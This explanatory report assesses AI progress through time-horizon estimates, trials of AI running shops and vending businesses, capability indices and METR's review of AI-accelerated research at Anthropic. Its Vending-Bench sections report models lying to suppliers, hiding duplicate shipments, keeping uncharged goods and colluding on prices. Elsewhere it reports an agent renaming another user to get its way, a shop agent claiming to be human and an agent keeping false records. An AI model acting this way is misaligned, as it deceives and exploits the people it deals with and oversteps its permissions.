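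People may not keep their lead in research ideas either. Interviewees said that humans came up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. The interviewees work for a company that sells these models, though they also criticised the agents' judgement.

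Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) likewise finds that some parts of AI research are becoming automated while humans remain involved, but it finds no significant end-to-end speedup.

### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, thinks these company records contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. In September, Naam (2026) had already expressed scepticism in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI would rapidly improve itself. His November essay compares the 80% time horizons that benchmarks imply with those seen in real work.

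Naam estimates time horizons from benchmarks using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The models that METR has tested link index scores to time horizons, so a new model's score can be converted into an estimated horizon. He compares these estimates with the workplace data from OpenAI and Google. The benchmark estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, the ratios are 111 and 114.

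Naam also estimates that the best models had reached a horizon of 26.7 hours by 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

METR's formula allows a rough check on the 12 minutes. Suppose that the tasks in OpenAI's two groups typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the ranges. The success rates then imply these horizons:

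| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 16 minutes for October is close enough to 12 that Naam's conversion looks reasonable. Multiplying 12 minutes by 33 gives a benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours, which also seems about right. Kinniment and colleagues measured 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. METR's 80% horizons have been four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, which would put the longest 80% horizon at roughly four and a half to seven hours.

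The figure of 26.7 hours is much harder to accept as an 80% horizon, because the 50% horizon would then be over 100 hours, about four times the longest that METR reported for public models in November. If 26.7 hours is a 50% horizon, Naam has compared it with internal horizons for a higher success rate. If it is an 80% horizon, the index probably overestimates the horizon METR would measure in its own tests. Either way, 33 and 41 are more credible than 133 and 177.

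### Three objections and a fourth

Naam's essay discusses the objection that the index might not be the ideal measure. This objection matters for the larger ratios, but the smaller ones don't depend on the index. Dividing METR's approximate 80% horizons of four and a half to seven hours by 12 minutes gives a ratio of about 23 to 34.

Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't published comparable detail, which he calls irresponsible. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so data from OpenAI and Google would miss the best agents. But a lead by Anthropic wouldn't explain the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's records with estimates for matching models. To make up a factor of 33, Anthropic's agents would also have to be about five doublings ahead, or 18 months at METR's current pace, and its public models have no such lead.

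The third, more serious objection is that some of the tasks researchers delegate may be impossible, perhaps because the agent lacks permission to use a file or because the bug isn't where the researcher thinks it is. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its tests, but nobody screens the tasks in everyday work. If 20% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. Counting only the possible tasks would then raise October's implied 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44. Naam's ratio of 33 would shrink to about 12 if his own estimate changed by the same factor.

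Whose time counts as "human time" could matter even more. METR's outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own programmers to make the same repairs, and its horizons are based largely on the times of people who are new to a project. OpenAI says only that its groups reflect the estimated time a human would take, without specifying how well that human knows the code. If it means a researcher who already knows the code, an internal horizon of 12 minutes would equal one to three and a half hours on METR's scale. That difference, together with a fair number of impossible tasks, could account for the whole factor of 33.

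Naam is right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of task a company can hand over to AI, but his ratios don't prove that the benchmarks are wrong by that much.

Naam says the gap is growing, and differences in definition do not easily explain that unless the tasks themselves have changed. From March to October, the implied 50% horizon at OpenAI grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months, compared with a factor of 3.8 at METR's rate. The implied 80% horizon grew by a factor of only 1.3, which fits Naam's claim that progress at high reliability has been much slower than the charts suggest.

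The 80% trend is very sensitive to small changes in the data. Neither group of tasks had a success rate near 80%, so the calculation extends the curve far beyond the data. If agents had completed 49% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October instead of 46%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 31 minutes instead of 16. If the trend based on the 46% result continued, agents would take about 11 years to reach 80% success on tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, compared with less than three years if the result had been 49%.

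## Trials that give AI a whole job

Even if an agent could reliably finish any task that takes a person a week, someone would still have to decide what it should do next, and in most roles that decision is part of the job. A shop manager has to choose the stock, remember what a supplier promised months ago, turn down a customer who claims a discount that doesn't exist, and notice when the takings don't match the sales. If the shop loses money, the manager has to explain why to the owner. Tests with a fixed brief leave out nearly all of this, so a few organisations have tried giving AI the whole job, some in simulations and some with real money.

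### Simulated jobs

For *TheAgentCompany* (2024), Xu, Song and colleagues built a simulated small software company with internal websites, files and a chat program. Language models simulate the other employees, and an agent often has to message them to get what it needs. *TheMCPCompany* (2025), which builds on the test, explains that a program checks several points in each task and gives partial credit for unfinished work. The best agent completed 30% of the tasks. One agent couldn't find the right colleague in the chat program, so it changed another user's name to that colleague's.

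Those agents are much less capable than today's. Each task also came with instructions, so the test was more like a set of office errands than a job.

Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, gives an agent the continuous job of running a simulated vending machine for a year. The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices, while sales vary with the season, the weather and the day of the week. In the original version, from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, but in one bad run it tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

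The current version is harsher. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may come late, and customers may demand refunds. The agents also have better tools for taking notes and setting reminders. The scores below come from the *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026).

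| Model | Developer | Average final bank balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | $8,018 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |

These balances leave out the cost of running the models, which is $810 per simulated year for Astra and $104 for Sol. Subtracting these costs reduces Astra's lead over Sol from $1,090 to about $380.

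Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Astra makes about a quarter of that. How soon models could close the gap depends on how we extend the trend. The straight line that Andon Labs fits to the record scores rises by $822 a month and would take nearly five years to reach $63,000. But the record also almost doubled in the roughly seven months between Opus 4.6 and Astra, and at that rate it would reach $63,000 in about 15 months. Growth must slow at some point, because one machine can serve only so many customers. The $63,000 is also a calculated figure, and an ordinary shopkeeper might make much less.

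The score is only the bank balance, so cheating can raise it. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous one had charged those lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that a supplier had forgotten to charge for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

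When several agents run competing vending machines, some also try to fix prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. Opus 5.5 behaved better here, considering collusion about thirty times and rejecting it every time. Still, few employers would want an agent that makes $9,000 partly by lying to suppliers and refusing refunds, since the employer would have to answer for it.

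Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable models available, came only 12th. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on the result, Fable realised it was being tested and remembered reading the paper about the test. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt and an exam question when customers complained, and it placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its suspicions were partly right, because the simulation does include dishonest suppliers. But the low score is hard to interpret, since we can't tell whether Fable would be so timid in a business it believed to be real.

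### On the open internet

The AI Village is more realistic, though its agents have goals rather than jobs. The non-profit Sage, which started it in April 2025, gives several models their own computers, internet access and a shared group chat, and lets the public watch. For the first goal, four agents had to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as possible. They raised about $2,000 in roughly a month. Later, the agents wrote a story and organised an event for it in a San Francisco park. A human volunteer hosted it, and 23 people came. While planning it, the agents lost time over a 93-person contact list that didn't exist.

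Much of the money and the audience probably came from people's curiosity about the experiment, which a human fundraiser couldn't rely on. The failures are more informative because nobody designed them. For example, an invented contact list can waste days of work if every agent assumes another has checked it.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices, ordered stock and dealt with customers in the office chat program. Andon Labs staff did the physical work and also played the wholesaler.

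Claudius lost money, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes several of its mistakes. When someone offered it $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes, which had become an office craze, for less than it had paid. It told customers to send payment to an account it had made up. Staff repeatedly talked it into discounts, and for two days it claimed to be a human who could deliver orders in a blue blazer.

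Claudius was good at finding suppliers, a skill that a bounded test might well have measured. But it lacked commercial sense and couldn't stick to a decision. After an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers were getting the staff discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, then offered them again within days.

In the second phase, Claudius, the agent running the shop, used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave it software for tracking customers and orders, a browser for comparing prices, reminders, and a constant display of what it had paid for each item. The shop largely stopped having weeks with a loss and expanded to New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on this phase, credits much of the improvement to procedures, such as requiring Claudius to look up both the price and the delivery date before quoting either.

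A second agent, Seymour Cash, was supposed to impose discipline as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash gave out more refunds and store credit instead, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its weaknesses.

Claudius also remained gullible. Both agents were ready to agree on a future price for a large quantity of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Wall Street Journal reporters who tested the system in their newsroom manipulated the agent into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

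By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson thought people couldn't run the office vending business much better than AI. His company builds these systems, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he readily points out their failures. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that about 25 journalists at Fortune tried to trick a newer agent, Vendo, into buying forbidden items. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior staff. That is encouraging after what happened at the Wall Street Journal, though it was a single attempt.

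Vendo did worse when dozens of orders arrived together. It lost track of several, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the event. False records are particularly harmful in a long job, because the agent later relies on them to work out what it still has to do.

### A store and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a store in San Francisco managed by Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired the staff after phone interviews. Luna had a much larger share of a manager's role than Claudius had.

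The store had made no profit by August, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the spare 999 on sale. It lost the staff rota the day after opening. Two doctors who visited in June to buy mugs found Luna offline, and the employee on duty had no authority to take their money. The mugs arrived in pieces after two weeks of emails and broken payment links.

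Luna had also written an attendance policy and then forgotten it. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna responded with warnings and extra training for months. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires confirmed the dismissal with the employee for *The First Human Fired by AI*. As a test of management, the months of delay seem more important than the dismissal itself, which made headlines as the first time an AI boss had fired a human. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

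Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has an AI manager called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. In the first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that when fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf for customers to see.

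Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that by June, Mona had 18,486 kronor left of its original 300,000 (about $28,000), a fall of 93.8% in under three months. This was probably not as bad as it sounds. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported in May, a few weeks after the café opened, that less than $5,000 was left, so most of the money was spent before opening or very soon afterwards. New cafés have to buy equipment and stock, and many run by people lose money at first. Without a similar café under a human manager to compare, we can't tell how much of the loss was Mona's fault. The egg and tomato orders were more clearly Mona's mistake, because anyone who had worked a day in that kitchen would have known not to place them.

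Neither business ran on the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better. But the newest models still fall short even at office work that involves no staff or goods to manage. Epoch AI again tested models on its staff's work in November, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six, including those two, met its standard for employees.

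### Is memory what's missing?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave an influential explanation for such failures in his essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025). He had tried to get models to help with his podcast, for example by editing transcripts, and found their work passable. But he couldn't teach them to improve the way he could teach a human assistant. He argues that people are useful largely because they build up context, learn from their failures and pick up small improvements as they practise.

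Patel compares using a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each play only once. After each attempt, the teacher writes instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the instructions become. Patel accepts that an agent can write notes for itself, but he expects notes to be a brittle substitute for learning through practice outside fields such as software, where much is already in text.

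Claudius's first month fits this view well. Although it could take notes, it brought back the discounts it had just abolished. In the second phase, customer records, reminders and checklists helped make the shop profitable without any new way of learning. Anthropic called the procedures a kind of "institutional memory". This seems to support the opposite view, but the model changed at the same time as the tools. Running the old Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools would show how much of the gain came from each.

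Vending-Bench 2 is more useful here because every model gets the same tools. Grok 4.3 finished with $35 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537. Better note-taking software can't explain that difference, and neither model could keep learning in Patel's sense. Newer models must be better at using their notes, negotiating or planning. Performance in this job improved hugely without on-the-job learning, which counts against the view that progress on whole roles must wait for it.

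The result doesn't refute Patel, though. Andon Labs found that the best models keep up a steady rate of tool use all year without getting worse. We would expect a person to get better, earning more in December than in January because by then they know the suppliers and customers. Andon Labs could test whether an agent also improves with experience by having it run the machine for a second year, once with its notes from the first and once without. If the notes raised its profit about as much as a year's experience would raise a person's, they would be a good enough substitute for memory, at least for running a vending machine.

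Several of the failures had little to do with memory. Luna had the attendance policy in its files and found it as soon as somebody asked. It failed to notice that the seventh or eighth late arrival was a reason to check the policy, and a weekly reminder might have fixed that. Handling the onion contract correctly required knowing an obscure law, or at least thinking to ask a lawyer. Mona's mistake with the eggs is closer to Patel's point, because a new barista learns what the kitchen can cook by working in it. An agent could keep a list of the equipment, but somebody has to realise that the list is needed, and similar problems will keep coming up.

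### Customer service at Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had a stronger reason to make AI work than the organisers of these small experiments, who want to see what goes wrong. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

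Klarna reversed its policy on human service but kept its AI assistant and expanded the assistant's share of the work. In November 2025, the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, about a fifth more than at the start. Many commentators had treated the policy reversal as proof that AI had failed at the job.

"The work of 853 agents" is an estimate based on the volume of enquiries, and doesn't mean that AI filled 853 roles. Answering questions about late refunds is a narrow application, even when AI does it millions of times. The remaining staff presumably handle disputes, frightened customers and cases the assistant has misunderstood. As with coding in a software engineer's job, automating the routine part lets Klarna manage with far fewer people, even if no AI could do any one person's whole job.

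### Layoffs blamed on AI

If AI were filling whole roles on a large scale, employment figures should show some sign of it. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, or around 0.3% of the roughly 1.7 million US layoffs and discharges in an ordinary month.

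The count could easily be too high. A company that hired too many people or is losing customers may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Other companies may cut staff to pay for AI, or because they expect future models to do the work, and then have to hire again. Even when a company honestly attributes job cuts to AI, the AI may not do anyone's whole job. It may only let fewer people do the same work, as at Klarna.

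Goldman's count could just as easily be too low, because employers can reduce a workforce without laying anyone off. They can leave vacancies unfilled, end a contract with an outside call centre or hire fewer graduates, and none of this would appear in the count. Some companies will also avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity.

The figure makes it unlikely that AI had replaced a large part of the American workforce by October 2026, since millions of lost roles would be hard to miss. But it doesn't show whether AI has begun to fill a few kinds of role completely. To find that out, researchers would need to follow particular jobs inside companies and record who does the work after a person leaves, how much of it colleagues take on, and whether the company advertises the job again a year later.

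## Measures of whether progress is speeding up

Trials of whole jobs are too few and too different from one another to show whether AI is improving faster than it used to. Two scores from different dates show the pace of improvement, but it takes at least three, all on the same scale, to tell whether that pace has changed. A single benchmark is rarely useful for long enough to provide three, because models soon score close to 100%. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into a *capability index*, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) that Naam used to estimate time horizons.

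### How a capability index works

Examiners have long used the same method to compare pupils who sat different papers. Every benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and every model an ability *C*. The expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer adjusts all these numbers together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

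Take three imaginary models, each released a year after the last, and two tests for which *a* is 1.

| | Score on old test | Score on new test | Fitted ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Model B | 90% | 25% | 2.2 |
| Model C | not tested | 75% | 4.4 |
| Fitted difficulty | 0 | 3.3 | |

On the old test, A's odds of success are even and B's are 9 to 1, so B's odds are nine times as high. On the new test, B's odds are 1 to 3 and C's are 3 to 1, so C's odds are nine times as high as B's. The natural logarithm of nine is about 2.2, so the fit places B 2.2 units above A and C 2.2 units above B, even though A and C have no test in common. It also predicts that A would score about 4% on the new test.

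The zero and the size of a unit are arbitrary, as in a temperature scale. On Epoch AI's scale, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with a range of about 151.5 to 158.4.

A straight line on the index already means fast progress, with the odds of success on any given test growing by the same factor every year. In METR's formula, multiplying the odds by a fixed factor multiplies the time horizon by a fixed factor, so a straight line on the index should mean that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. If the line becomes twice as steep, the horizon doubles in half the time.

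Equal gains in points aren't always equally useful. The step from model A to model B would raise a score of 1% on another test to about 8%, or a score of 90% to almost 99%. The first improvement would probably be of no use to an employer, but the second might remove the need to check every result. The index also has the same limits as its benchmarks, which mostly use tasks that are "well-defined, self-contained, and easily verified", as the newsletter Understanding AI puts it.

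The best ECI score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before, a change that came at roughly the time when labs began training models to reason. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. Two straight lines fitted the data best, one for reasoning models and one for all others, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other curves fitted nearly as well.

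### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

It is harder to tell from outside whether a second acceleration has begun, because labs use their newest models for months before releasing them. METR tried to find out from inside one lab in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free.

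Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, and partly on evidence that METR couldn't publish. The estimates vary considerably with the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
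| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The interval in the second row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) explains that the much wider range in the third row comes from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and that METR found most of the alternative distributions fitted the data about equally well.

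METR offers two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The 1.4 figure may still be the more relevant one for employers who can buy from any lab, because they care about how fast the best model on sale improves.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic's researchers disagree about this estimate. One said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

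Readers can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say where a redaction mattered. It acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. A doubling of pace on benchmarks is reasonably well supported for Anthropic, but outsiders have to rely largely on METR's judgment about the main cause.

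### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

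In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report was less definite and described an overall speedup of more than a factor of two as plausible. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

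On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the acceleration threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because expecting a twofold speed-up is enough to meet the threshold. But the statement is therefore partly a forecast, so it shouldn't count as a second measurement confirming METR's. Cotra had gone further four days earlier, concluding from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

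### One jump or a lasting change?

Anthropic's Mythos models, which first appeared in 2026, are a new family, more capable than its Opus models. Someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress then continued at the old pace. A single jump would matter much less for the future than a lasting change in pace.

If the index used to rise by 15 points a year, a one-time jump of 7.5 points followed by the old pace would put it 15 points higher after six months, and so would a doubled pace without a jump. After a year, the gain would be 22.5 points with the jump and 30 with the doubled pace. Unreleased models help to distinguish a jump from a faster pace because they extend the record. METR dated them by when most Anthropic employees could use them, and they continued along the steeper line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential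 RSI in 2027*, notes that adding the latest of these models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

This is good evidence against a jump with no change of pace, but it doesn't rule out a jump followed by a smaller change of pace. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart with both and finds a good fit with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the faster progress began ten weeks after employees first had Mythos. Such a delay makes sense because researchers need time to learn to use a better model and then months to train new ones. dprkay still thinks METR is right that the current pace is about double the earlier one, but suspects it was nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026.

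*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread started in 2024 by a pseudonymous author, raises a more difficult objection. When progress sped up that year, OpenAI's models improved faster while Anthropic's continued at their old rate. Anthropic's speedup came in late 2025 and looks much the same, with the rate of improvement suddenly doubling and the trend roughly straight before and after. Each company has therefore sped up once, and the best models overall are not improving at four times the original pace. nostalgebraist asks why the second speedup can't be explained simply by Anthropic adopting large-scale reasoning training late.

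That would explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. It would also fit METR's horizons for public models, which double every 3.6 months, within the range METR estimated in January for earlier years. One researcher METR interviewed preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. METR's attribution to AI deserves more weight than a comment thread's explanation, because METR has seen evidence that nostalgebraist hasn't. If a single change in training caused the bend, Anthropic's line should stay straight at its new slope. If AI keeps speeding up research, the line should steepen again, and other labs should show the same bend as they automate more of their work.

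### Why pretraining loss gives a different picture

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published another measure, *pretraining loss*, for 13 of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki wanted developers to have a common measure for safety standards, and accepted that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

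Before a model has any reinforcement learning, it learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is the average of

$$-\ln p$$

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40%, and 0.876 to about 42%. Unlike a benchmark score, loss needs no marking scheme and has no ceiling of 100% for current models to reach.

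Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the speed-up at four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows such an acceleration.

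The bend in the curve may have a fairly ordinary explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of computing power available. An OpenAI executive had given a similar account of the first of the new models. If gw is right, the steep part of the curve mostly reflects OpenAI catching up, and projecting that pace several years ahead would be a mistake.

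It is less clear why the capability indices didn't change slope too. These figures come from *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's reply to Pachocki.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 is 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 by more than a year's progress at the old rate, yet scores 12 points less. In Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer argues that a limit based on loss alone would miss such gains.

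METR's note of 5 December, which had less review than its usual reports, offers a hypothesis for why the loss and the index can show different trends. Models also differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer, and benchmarks usually let them write plenty. A lab can therefore raise its index score by training a model to reason better, even if its pretraining doesn't improve. If progress then shifts back towards pretraining, the loss can drop quickly without a matching acceleration in the index. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly.

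### Better models, faster research, better models

If AI helps researchers build better models, those models can help with the next ones, and progress could keep accelerating without more people. Cotra works out how much help a doubling of the overall pace would require. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If compute provides a share *c* of normal progress and AI speeds up only the methods, their improvement has to become faster by a factor of

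$$\frac{2-c}{1-c}$$

which is 2.5 if *c* is one third and 3 if it is one half. Finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' work. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays fixed, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much work. Cotra also allows for easy ideas running out faster, and arrives at a very uncertain figure of ten. In other words, each researcher would need to do everything ten times as fast.

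In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. They voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Estimates of the speed-up required are just as uncertain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at about five times, while Anthropic's own statements at that time implied about 40.

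How much AI can speed up its own development depends on the steps it doesn't shorten. Suppose a new generation of models takes six months to develop, and each generation makes researchers 30% faster than the last one did. The table compares a lab where this speeds up every step with one where three of the six months are a training run of fixed length.

| Generation | Months needed if AI speeds up everything | Months needed with a fixed three-month training run |
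|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 4.1 |

By the fifth generation, the first lab is working almost three times as fast as it did at the start, and the second one and a half times as fast. The second can never more than double its starting speed, however good its models become. Real labs can buy more chips, run smaller experiments or find ways to train with less computation, so their limit is less rigid than the table's. But chips cost money and take time to make, and dprkay suspects that the share of training compute going to reinforcement learning is already too high to double again.

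METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis. Human judgement is a plausible bottleneck. If agents run ten times as many experiments and people have to decide which results matter, reviewing those results can become the slow step. In June, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 was strong on hard software problems but chose poor measures of success in a more open-ended research task. By September, METR (2026) found that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better at tasks with checkable results, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

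### Does this speed up writing and whole jobs?

METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that the findings may not carry over to more complex work. It is still reasonable to expect some benefit, because researchers who save time on programming can use it for other work, including finding better ways to train a model's judgement. A stronger pretrained model also probably gives every later stage of training a better start.

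Feedback on judgement tasks is still slow, though. Expert readers need weeks to compare models on long stories, however quickly labs release new models. It may take months to find out that a shop manager's decision about a supplier was wrong, and faster coding doesn't shorten that wait. Simulations such as Vending-Bench compress a year into a much shorter test, but they only cover the difficulties their designers thought to include. So faster progress in checkable work should help with judgement tasks too, but probably by less and after a delay.

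Loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, could be an easy check because it doesn't require a task with a right answer. OpenAI measured it on its own code, and a lab could also measure it on newly published journalism and fiction to see whether the same models improved as sharply there. The results would show whether the models were getting better at predicting how people write, which is a very different skill from writing well.

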